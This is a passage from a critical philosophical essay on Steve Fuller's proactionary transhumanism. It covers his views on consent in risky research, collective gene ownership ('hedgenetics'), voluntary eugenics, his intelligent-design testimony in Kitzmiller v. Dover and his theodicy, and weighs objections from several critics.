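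In the IEET essay, Fuller concedes that the usual concerns about exploiting economically vulnerable subjects apply and "may even be intensified". He then returns to the presumption that people can judge risks for themselves, which poverty and desperation put in doubt.

Fuller writes that the only obvious reason for today's strict standard of consent is the insurance premiums that universities would have to pay if they relaxed it. But those premiums roughly reflect the injuries that insurers expect. Suppose that ten of the two hundred volunteers for the gene therapy develop cancer, and that each case costs $200,000 in care and lost earnings. (The figures are invented.) If the company has to compensate them fully, it or its insurer pays $2 million. If the law caps the company's liability at $20,000 a person, the same ten people develop cancer, but the company or its insurer pays only $200,000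 and the volunteers bear the other $1.8 million.

This is hard to reconcile with what Fuller said three years earlier. In 2014 he told the Breakthrough Institute that proactionaries could improve on the past by being clearer about what counts as adequate compensation, and the welfare-state essay went as far as restitution. A state fund that paid injured subjects in full, whoever was at fault, would fit those statements, though it would cost more than the present arrangements. Together with fair fees and independent advice, it would answer much of the worry about poor volunteers.

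### People who never agreed

In 2014, surgeons at a Pittsburgh hospital planned to replace the blood of ten gunshot and stabbing victims with cold saline, to slow their cells and gain time to operate. The victims would be unable to consent. Fuller told the Institute of Art and Ideas' magazine, in *Suspended Ethics?*, that the story also showed how restrictive research codes are, since a person apparently has to be on the verge of death before joining a risky experiment that offers the promise of something more.

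However, the example gives little support to a wider programme. American rules allow such trials without consent only where the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unsatisfactory and the experiment might help that patient. Researchers must also consult the local community beforehand. These rules would not justify using someone for the benefit of other people, which is what "sacrificed for science" suggests.

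Fuller's position on compulsion is not as firm as it should be. His Lifeboat Foundation essay describes the social policy scholar Richard Titmuss as holding that citizens have a duty to serve as research subjects because they have all benefited from experiments on others. Fuller prefers a right to take part, an idea he credits to the bioethicist Sarah Chan. He argues that if a state required people to join drug trials, as it requires jury duty, a multinational drug company would probably be the one to benefit. This is a sensible objection to conscripting people for a company's profit, but unlike an objection based on consent, it would no longer apply if the state owned the drugs.

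Fuller is similarly relaxed about surveillance. He told the Breakthrough Institute that the writer Kevin Kelly was basically right that our main concern with Facebook, Google and the National Security Agency should be whether we can use what they learn about us for our own purposes. Access to the findings is valuable, but people who receive them after the experiment can no longer decline to take part.

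Fuller's main safeguards are publishing the results and compensating the injured. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals from 1936 onwards, and in 1974 the US government settled a lawsuit over the study for $10 million. Better publicity and earlier payment would have helped the men in the study, but the doctors would still have lied to them. Compensation can repair some of the damage to people who agreed to a risk, but it cannot replace consent that researchers never asked for.

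Fuller might not accept public revulsion as evidence on this point. In *Transhumanism as the Heir of Ethical Modernism* (2015), he says that a conflict between ethics and ordinary morality is at most a public relations problem, and quite possibly a sign that the ethics is valid. Moral reformers have often shocked their contemporaries. But the professionals at Tuskegee also had reasons for what they did, and public outrage, an expression of ordinary morality, stopped them.

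### Owning genes together

Hedgenetics is Fuller and Lipińska's most concrete proposal for giving research subjects some power. The case of Limone sul Garda, an Italian village, helps show how it might work. A few dozen people from the village carry a rare gene variant that seems to protect them from heart disease. An American company, Esperion, developed a drug based on the protein the variant produces, and Pfizer bought Esperion in 2004 for $1.3 billion.

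Under hedgenetics, the law would recognise the variant as something its carriers can own. Scalambrino quotes Fuller and Lipińska's complaint that a patent can give an "inventor" exclusive use of a gene and deprive the person it came from. They want to reverse this. The carriers would hold the right as a group, together with a duty to look after the gene. They could approach researchers with their own concerns, and bargain with Esperion over a share of the profits before giving any blood. They would also hedge against changes in the gene's value, as a fund does, perhaps by taking some of the money in advance. That would have been wise here, because the drug disappointed in a later trial and its developer dropped it in 2016.

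The proposal addresses a gap in American law, which, Simana (2023) argues in *Genetic Property Governance*, lets only one party own an individual's genome and fails to accommodate its familial and collective aspects. David and Meredith credit Fuller and Lipińska with trying to bring fairness into a future that markets and laboratories would otherwise shape. But they find it paradoxical to call genes intellectual property if a group holds them collectively to keep companies from privatizing them and they pass directly into the public domain.

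The villagers could answer that a few dozen owners are not the public. They could license the variant to one company and refuse another, as a firm does. This removes the paradox but brings back the problem with patents, because the villagers could also hold out for a price that kept the drug from people who needed it. If they gave up the power to refuse, they would have little to bargain with.

Scalambrino is worried because people have to accept that genes can be property before society can decide who owns them. If the process stalls or somebody diverts it after the first step, individuals will have become capital that they don't own. Something like this has happened with cells. In 1990 the Supreme Court of California ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient, did not own the cells his doctors had taken from him and turned into a patented cell line, though he could sue them for not telling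 him their plans. Fuller and Lipińska reply that a ban on gene patents would leave no law to invoke when abuse occurs. But a legislature can forbid the misuse of genes without making them property.

Ownership may not protect people for long. *Gene Stewards* (Simana, 2024) reports that testing companies, biobanks and others exploit their advantages in power and information, for example by requiring people to waive their property rights. A group could hire a lawyer and resist such terms better than one person could. But a member who disagreed with the majority would have to live with its decision, and Scalambrino doubts that people who agreed to become capital would also agree to let popular opinion control it. He adds that some would object to capitalising themselves at all. *Morphological Freedom and the Question of Responsibility and Representation in Transhumanism* (Fuller, 2016) would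 do little to reassure them, since it says that transhumanists' demand for the freedom to change form amounts to a desire "for humans to exist as capital already does".

Hedgenetics also helps only people whose genes somebody wants. Most of the poor volunteers in drug-safety trials have nothing rare to sell.

### Eugenics by choice

Fuller and Lipińska (2014) subtitled the biology chapter of *The proactionary imperative* "recovering the science of eugenics". According to Scalambrino, they write "Yes, this is eugenics" and then distinguish their version from both the old authoritarian, state-run kind and a free market in which parents design babies as they please.

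Fuller described the alternative in his answer to Lynch's criticisms, *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (Fuller, 2016). We already ask responsible citizens to consider which policies would benefit everyone, and he suggests we might also ask them to consider what sort of people should inhabit their society. Legislators would absorb this outlook first and the public later, until individuals judged for themselves whether having another child was likely to benefit everyone, and refrained if they thought it was not. Fuller calls this the internalisation of natural selection, which probably explains another phrase that Elliott quotes from the book, that "we must have the courage to adopt the role of Natural Selector".

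Fuller admits that readers may find this "quite logical or totally scary", and thinks that Nazi atrocities cloud our judgement of it. Robert Sparrow's *A not so new eugenics* describes other philosophers who advocate a new eugenics and similarly say that the old horrors should not stop us from using recent advances in biology.

They are right that an idea is not false because the Nazis held a version of it. Searle fears that Fuller goes further. Utopia or Dystopia's *Was Nazi Evil Unique?* quotes Fuller's statement in *Humanity 2.0* that we must envisage "a transformation in the normative image of Nazi Germany", helped along by the deaths of those who remember it. Searle reads this as a plea for reassessment, but it could also be a forecast. Searle's own account of Hitler also gives Fuller a partial defence. Following the historian Timothy Snyder, Searle says Hitler thought humans could never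 rise above the struggle of animals, which is close to the opposite of Fuller's view.

Sweden set a bad precedent too. It was a democracy with a generous welfare state, yet it sterilised some 60,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. Fuller says that even welfare-state eugenicists worked with crude ideas of "ability" and "disability", and that unfortunate policies followed. He still believes that history is moving in this direction and "to a better place". But this concession weakens his case more than the Nazi comparison does, because it concerns the kind of state he admires. He offers no test by which legislators could tell whether their own idea of disability was still crude.

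Searle cites the technologist Ramez Naam, who supports enhancement but points out that thousands of genes contribute to a trait such as intelligence, and that changing some of them might raise the risk of schizophrenia. David and Meredith accept that a liberating eugenics may be possible but say that people still dispute where it ends and oppressive eugenics begins. Fuller also expects some experiments in changing the human form to fail, leaving people who consider themselves disabled, or whom others consider disabled. He asks how resources could then be distributed justly, but his only hint of an answer is that a basic income might work for these people a little like bankruptcy law.

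Searle also finds it odd that the book says so little about protecting children, given that eugenics has always aimed at reproduction. Children cannot consent to their genes, but this alone does not rule out choosing genes for them, since nobody consents to the genes they get by chance either. When parents have a child vaccinated, we judge the decision by whether it is good for the child, whereas Fuller's citizens would ask whether the child's birth was good for everyone else.

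## Theology and intelligent design as foundations

Fuller's citizens would have to look at humanity as if from outside to judge whether a birth is good for everyone. He thinks people can do this because God made them in his image. This belief also underlies his defence of intelligent design, and both Darwinians and Christians have objected to it.

### From the image of God to the remaking of nature

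Fuller gives the fullest version of the four-step argument in *Knowledge*, and Lynch sets out much of it in his 2016 review.

1. God made humans in his image, so human minds differ from God's in degree and not in kind.

2. This explains why science works. Physicists state laws that they expect to hold even at the centre of a black hole, where nobody could observe anything, and they state them with a mathematical precision that no animal needs. Fuller thinks they can do this because God wrote nature in a language that minds like his can read.

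3. Darwinian evolution cannot explain it. Natural selection fits animals to their surroundings, whereas science "takes us out of our natural habitats" and leads us to replace them. Naturalists hold that everything belongs to the natural world, so they owe an account of how natural creatures came to do science, and Fuller thinks they have none.

4. People who can read the design can take up the designer's standpoint and carry on his work, which includes redesigning themselves.

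The last step does not follow from the others. An art restorer may know exactly how Vermeer mixed his paints without being entitled to repaint his pictures. Fuller supplies the missing premise with an unusual reading of Genesis, in which matter already existed when God began creating and resisted his intentions. On this reading, God is not all-powerful, creation is unfinished, and humans are apprentices who can help complete it. In his reply to Lynch, Fuller acknowledges that his vision is likely to disturb ordinary churchgoers, who would rather not take that part of Genesis too literally.

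### What Fuller defended in Dover

In October 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, voted six to three to make students aware of "gaps/problems" in Darwin's theory and of alternatives, including intelligent design. Ninth-grade biology students were to hear a statement that said the theory "is not a fact" and referred them to the book *Of Pandas and People*. Eleven parents sued. A year after the vote, Fuller testified for the board as an expert on the history, philosophy and sociology of science.

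According to the TalkOrigins Archive's transcript of *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, Fuller testified that intelligent design is science, not religion or creationism, and that it is as testable as evolutionary theory by the same criteria. He also denied that science has to be limited to natural causes. He told the court that he was a philosophical naturalist, and that a society might need to start from belief in one God before it could take scientific questions seriously.

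Much of his testimony was about how scientists treat rival theories. Gregor Mendel, the monk who founded genetics, believed that God had created the traits of his peas, and biologists accepted his results once they could interpret them naturalistically. Fuller added that a new theory can hardly get a fair test today, because most money and laboratories are devoted to the dominant one. He also thought biologists exaggerate how much they depend on evolutionary theory, since their daily work continues even though they still dispute whether selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. He cited the historian Nicolas Rasmussen, who found that at most 10% of articles in the biology journals of 1989 mentioned evolution or natural selection in their keywords or abstracts.

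The Mendel example rightly shows that an idea's religious origin does not make it false, but any botanist could check Mendel's ratios by growing peas. For intelligent design, Fuller offered the biochemist Michael Behe's cell structures, which natural selection has had difficulty explaining, and the mathematician William Dembski's attempt to separate design from chance and necessity. A difficulty for natural selection is not yet evidence for design. Rasmussen's count also proves little, because structural engineers rely on Newton but seldom mention him in their abstracts.

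Judge John E. Jones III (2005), in *Kitzmiller et al. v Dover Area School District et al*, ruled that the policy was unconstitutional because it endorsed a religious view. He relied heavily on the drafting history of *Of Pandas and People*. Soon after the Supreme Court barred states in 1987 from requiring public schools to teach creation science, a new draft of the book replaced about 150 uses of "creation" and related words with "intelligent design" but kept the same definition.

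Jones also used Fuller's statements against the defence, which had called him as a witness. Fuller had said in a deposition that intelligent design was a modern view of creationism and that the statement to students was misleading. He had also testified that the movement wanted to change the ground rules of science to admit the supernatural. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Scientific Revolution 101* (2005), a blog post from the plaintiffs' side, reports that lawyers spent the latter part of his cross-examination on apparent contradictions of this kind. Jones was a little unfair to contrast Fuller with two other defence experts who denied that intelligent design is creationism, because Fuller had denied it on the stand too.

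In excerpts from his ruling published by the American Institute of Physics, Judge Jones gives three reasons why intelligent design is not science: it permits supernatural causes, it treats any problem for evolution as support for design, and scientists have refuted its attacks on evolution. But the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Says ‘Intelligent Design’ Is Not Science* quotes him as taking no position on whether the arguments for intelligent design "may be true". The first reason is the most open to dispute. After a similar ruling in 1982, the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that creationists do make testable claims, and the trouble is that those claims have failed the tests.

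The ruling decided what the board could do in its classrooms and did not address Fuller's theology. It does count against his claim that intelligent design is not religious, but his later work is stronger evidence against that claim. Ten years after the trial, in *Knowledge*, he described his position as a "Left Creationist" affirmation of science.

Fuller's creationism is not the biblical kind. Biblical creationists usually take Genesis as a record of what happened, and many conclude that God made each kind of creature separately and that the Earth is young. Fuller says the metaphysically interesting question about evolution is whether humans can understand and direct it so as to flourish indefinitely, not whether it is true. Biblical creationists see the design of living things as a reason to revere their maker, while Fuller treats it more like a set of plans that later engineers may improve.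 The "left" part includes what he calls epistemic justice, a kind of affirmative action that would give intelligent design theorists a place in scientific debate.

### Explaining science without a designer

Lynch's main objection is to the third step. He thinks scientific ability may be a by-product of capacities that evolved for other purposes, which human institutions then developed. Reading is a simple example of such a by-product. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced an organ for reading. Most children can still learn to read because they use eyes and a capacity for language that evolved for other things, and nobody takes this ability as evidence that God designed them to read. Science could have arisen in a similar way, though it took much longer and needed universities, instruments and critics.

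Lynch calls science a peculiar result of cultural evolution. In his account, groups whose members cooperate may outcompete groups whose members don't, and ideas can spread independently. Once religion was no longer tied to group membership in the modern world, people could borrow and combine ideas more freely. In *After the Gold Rush* (2018), Lynch draws on Fuller's own second book, published in 1989, which treated evolutionary biology as the basis for a science of science. He uses it to develop an alternative to what his subtitle calls Fuller's "theosis", the process by which humans become godlike.

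Lynch also denies that Darwinians must treat useful beliefs as true. An animal that wrongly suspects a predator in the bushes loses little, while one that ignores a real predator may die, so evolution can favour false alarms. This answers Fuller, but it also opens the way to a better argument, made by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. He argues that if evolution rewards useful beliefs whether or not they are true, naturalists have no good reason to trust their own minds, including their belief in evolution. The best reply is that scientists do not rely on unaided minds. They check one another's results with instruments, and they have often had to abandon beliefs that seemed obvious, such as that the Earth stands still. These corrections are about what we should expect if clever animals slowly built the institutions of science, whereas we might have expected to understand nature sooner if God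 had designed it for us to understand.

None of this explains why the universe has simple mathematical laws. Lynch says little about that, and someone could reasonably give a religious answer. But a God who made an orderly universe need not have used intelligent design in biology, let alone have wanted humans to redesign themselves.

Lynch is also right to criticize Fuller's use of disagreements among biologists, who can dispute how evolution works without doubting that it happened. Richard Dawkins thinks adaptation gives evolution clear directions, whereas Stephen Jay Gould gave more weight to accident and the constraints of history. Fuller reads Dawkins as inadvertently supporting the view that the universe was always going to produce us, but neither biologist thought that humans were inevitable. Fuller similarly treats research on how embryos develop as a tacit admission of design by biologists,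 because it shows that the variation available to evolution is not entirely random. Lynch replies that earlier evolution can itself impose those limits.

Fuller's history of biology has a related problem. He separates molecular biology, which he associates with information and design, from Darwin's natural history. Yet Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, connected that discovery directly with Darwinian evolution. Fuller also calls Darwin pessimistic about human intervention in nature, but Lynch points out that Darwin learned from pigeon breeding that people could produce real novelties. Darwin's predecessors believed that fixed natural types limited what breeders could do. A Darwinian can therefore believe in human enhancement, as many transhumanists do.

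### Suffering and the higher purpose

Defenders of God's goodness often say that suffering serves some good we cannot yet see. Fuller's theodicy applies the same reasoning to human progress, and Lynch quotes his claim in *Knowledge* that "total knowledge will justify all the sacrifices that have preceded it".

Lynch objects that appealing to an unspecified future good can excuse any amount of suffering, because defenders can always suppose that the good is large enough to outweigh it. He finds it hard to believe that anyone could accept the Gulag and the Holocaust as parts of a larger plan, and he compares Fuller to a Leninist who breaks eggs now for the sake of a later omelette.

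Believers may think God permits cancer for a reason, but most do not conclude that they may give people cancer. Saint Paul rejected the suggestion that Christians should do evil so that good may come. Fuller, however, allows people to take up God's standpoint, so they could justify causing harm with the same reasons believers give for God permitting it. This makes Lynch's objection more serious for him than for an ordinary churchgoer.

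The weaker God in Fuller's reading of Genesis does not help justify suffering. If God had to struggle with matter, some suffering happened because he could not prevent it, and nobody needs to find a purpose in it. But a God who could not prevent the Holocaust cannot guarantee that history will end well enough to justify it.

Fuller's reply, in the same issue of *Symposion*, begins with responsibility. He dislikes deference to experts, and he also dislikes humility, because he thinks people use it to protect themselves from correction. Scholars who profess ambivalence about science and technology, he says, avoid having to answer for anything. He prefers Jean-Paul Sartre's view that people are responsible for what they fail to do as well as for what they do. On this view, a regulator who blocks a useful drug is responsible for the patients who die without it. Advocates of precaution should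 accept this. However, Sartre also thought that there was no God and no plan to excuse our choices, so people who accept his view must also answer for everyone they sacrifice.

Fuller's view of compassion draws on the Christianity that followed John Calvin, in which the humane virtues of Jesus came to matter only as means to an end. He argues that compassion does harm if it makes people feel secure when they are in real danger, and that it should lead them to a rational understanding that their plight "serves a higher purpose". He is right that false comfort can be cruel, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis that the patient could have acted on. But if one of the gene-therapy volunteers developed cancer and Fuller told her that it served a higher purpose, that would also be false comfort unless he could say what the purpose was and why anyone should expect it to come about.

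Fuller also defends looking at humanity in the aggregate. He says that considering every individual's fate as if each counted equally is both democratic and godlike, and he compares it to an election in which every vote helps to bind everyone. He admits that majorities can dominate minorities in this way. He then cites Immanuel Kant in support, whose moral agent chooses as if casting a vote on behalf of everyone. But Kant also held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, a rule meant to stop majorities from making the sacrifices that worry Lynch. Counting people equally does not require accepting that one person's gain can make up for another's death.

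The most original part of the reply is Fuller's argument, following Leibniz, that what looks like evil in God's creation is really our own ignorance, and so a kind of error. On this view, we normally learn by letting an error happen and using it, and then trying to prevent it. This is a fair description of how engineers learn from a bridge collapse, but it fits Tuskegee poorly, because the doctors there knowingly withheld a cure and were not acting out of ignorance.

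Fuller never answers Lynch's main point, that his theodicy sets no limit. He calls human progress a "bold hypothesis" in Popper's sense and expects "several significant hits along the way", but he does not say how many would be too many. Popper called a hypothesis bold because it could fail, and Fuller himself dismisses his colleagues' ambivalence as "the polite face of unfalsifiability". By that standard, he should say how much suffering would show the project to be a mistake. Instead, he says that the longer humanity beats the odds, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing, but people who had survived a series of dangerous gambles by luck could say the same.

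Lynch goes too far when he calls Fuller's philosophy peculiarly indifferent to human suffering, because Fuller also wants injured people to receive compensation. But that demand does not come from theodicy. If a later good has already justified a person's injury, it is unclear why anyone still owes that person compensation.

### Other ways of being godlike

In "Humanity 4.5" (*First Things*, volume 257, 2015), the classicist Mark Shiffman objects to Fuller on Christian grounds, accusing him of mistaking Gnosticism for Christianity. Many ancient Gnostics taught that a lesser god made the material world, and that a divine spark trapped in the body could escape through special knowledge. Shiffman argues that transhumanists similarly picture a person as a consciousness housed in a machine made of flesh. The American Conservative's *Transhumanism & Modern Gnosticism* reprints long extracts from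 the essay, including his complaint that Fuller's humans become godlike by their own efforts instead of through "humble prayer and petition and self-giving love".

Shiffman traces the mistake to the late medieval philosophers Duns Scotus, on whom Fuller relies, and William of Ockham, who denied that general kinds exist outside the mind. In his view, their doctrines displaced an older philosophy, whose last great defender was Thomas Aquinas, and led people to see nature as material for the will.

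In a comment that The American Conservative added to the article, Fuller wrote that Shiffman "has got the theology of it right" and was right to "ferret out the hidden Gnosticism". His agreement settles much of the dispute over how to describe him, although the label does not fit perfectly. Gnostics usually despised the maker of the material world, whereas Fuller wants to imitate him. The label fits Fuller's attitude to the body better. In *Knowledge* he imagines a being that might abandon much of its "carbon-based biological inheritance" and be resurrected in a form that impedes its divine qualities less. Christians traditionally hope for the resurrection of the body, so they have good reason to call this a different religion. Non-Christians have no reason to mind the heresy, and to object they would need a separate argument that people lose something by leaving their bodies.

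Malapi-Nelson, who had also written a reply to Shiffman in 2016, gives a more sympathetic account. He thinks Fuller defends intelligent design and transhumanism because he fears for human dignity in an age of disruptive technology. On this reading, Fuller wants to keep humans special, so he attacks both Darwin, who made humans one animal among others, and the sociologist Bruno Latour, who spread agency across people and things so that nobody in particular is responsible. Malapi-Nelson also describes Fuller's interest in Russian cosmism, a movement whose followers hoped to travel through space, collect the scattered particles of the dead and bring the dead back to life. The Orthodox Church condemned cosmism as heresy, but the hope of physically reassembling the dead suggests that cosmists did not despise matter.

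This is a plausible account of Fuller's motives, but it is weak as a defence of human dignity. As Malapi-Nelson himself shows, Fuller thinks *Homo sapiens* has to earn its humanity and that many of us fail. Christians have usually taken the image of God to mean the opposite: a newborn baby or a man with dementia bears the image whatever he can do, so nobody may use him. If people have to earn their likeness to God, the doctrine no longer protects those who most need it.

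David and Meredith question whether Christianity leads to Fuller's conclusions. They describe several ways of "being god" in the Western tradition. One God sets a clockwork universe going, and Newton later discovers how it runs. Another works through intermediaries such as Moses and Jesus, and a third lives in nature and punishes humans who fail to look after it. Fuller and Lipińska choose a fourth picture, in which humans become conscious and then have to master existence and become gods themselves. With so many options, David and Meredith argue, "none is 'imperative'", playing on the title of *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). They also find it odd that Fuller, a sociologist, does not explain his own religion sociologically.

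Fuller has to argue for his choice because there are three other options, though he may still have chosen correctly. David and Meredith call it "rather heretical" to think that everyone can transcend the body within this life. The hope of becoming godlike is not heretical in itself. Eastern Orthodox Christians have taught theosis for many centuries, and the fourth-century bishop Athanasius wrote that God became human so that humans might become god. But the Orthodox expect this as a gift from God and prepare for it through prayer and fasting. Fuller adopts their goal but would reach it through technology, which the older doctrine gives him no reason to do.

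### Whether the proactionary principle needs God

More's version of the principle contains no theology, so refuting intelligent design would not weaken it. The regulator who applies it to the gene therapy compares the likely cancers with the likely benefits, and would reach the same answer whether or not God made the volunteers in his image. Secular transhumanism is also not new. Fuller himself notes that Julian Huxley, whom he credits with the word "transhumanism", was officially non-religious.

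In Fuller's more demanding version, people should regard their own lives as negotiable and accept losses whose benefits may go to strangers in a later generation. More's appeal to freedom cannot justify this, because a free person may decline. A secular utilitarian could support some of it, but would want to know how large and how probable the benefits are. Theodicy lets Fuller skip that question by assuming that the losses will prove worthwhile. His weaker suggestion, that God's existence may be only a useful assumption, cannot justify the losses in the same way, because an assumption may give researchers the courage to start a trial but cannot make the treatment safer.

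Believing that humans are made in the image of God does not commit anyone to Fuller's ethics either. In Genesis, God also puts Adam in the garden "to dress it and to keep it", and a Christian who takes that verse as seriously as Fuller takes the image of God could support precautionary regulation.
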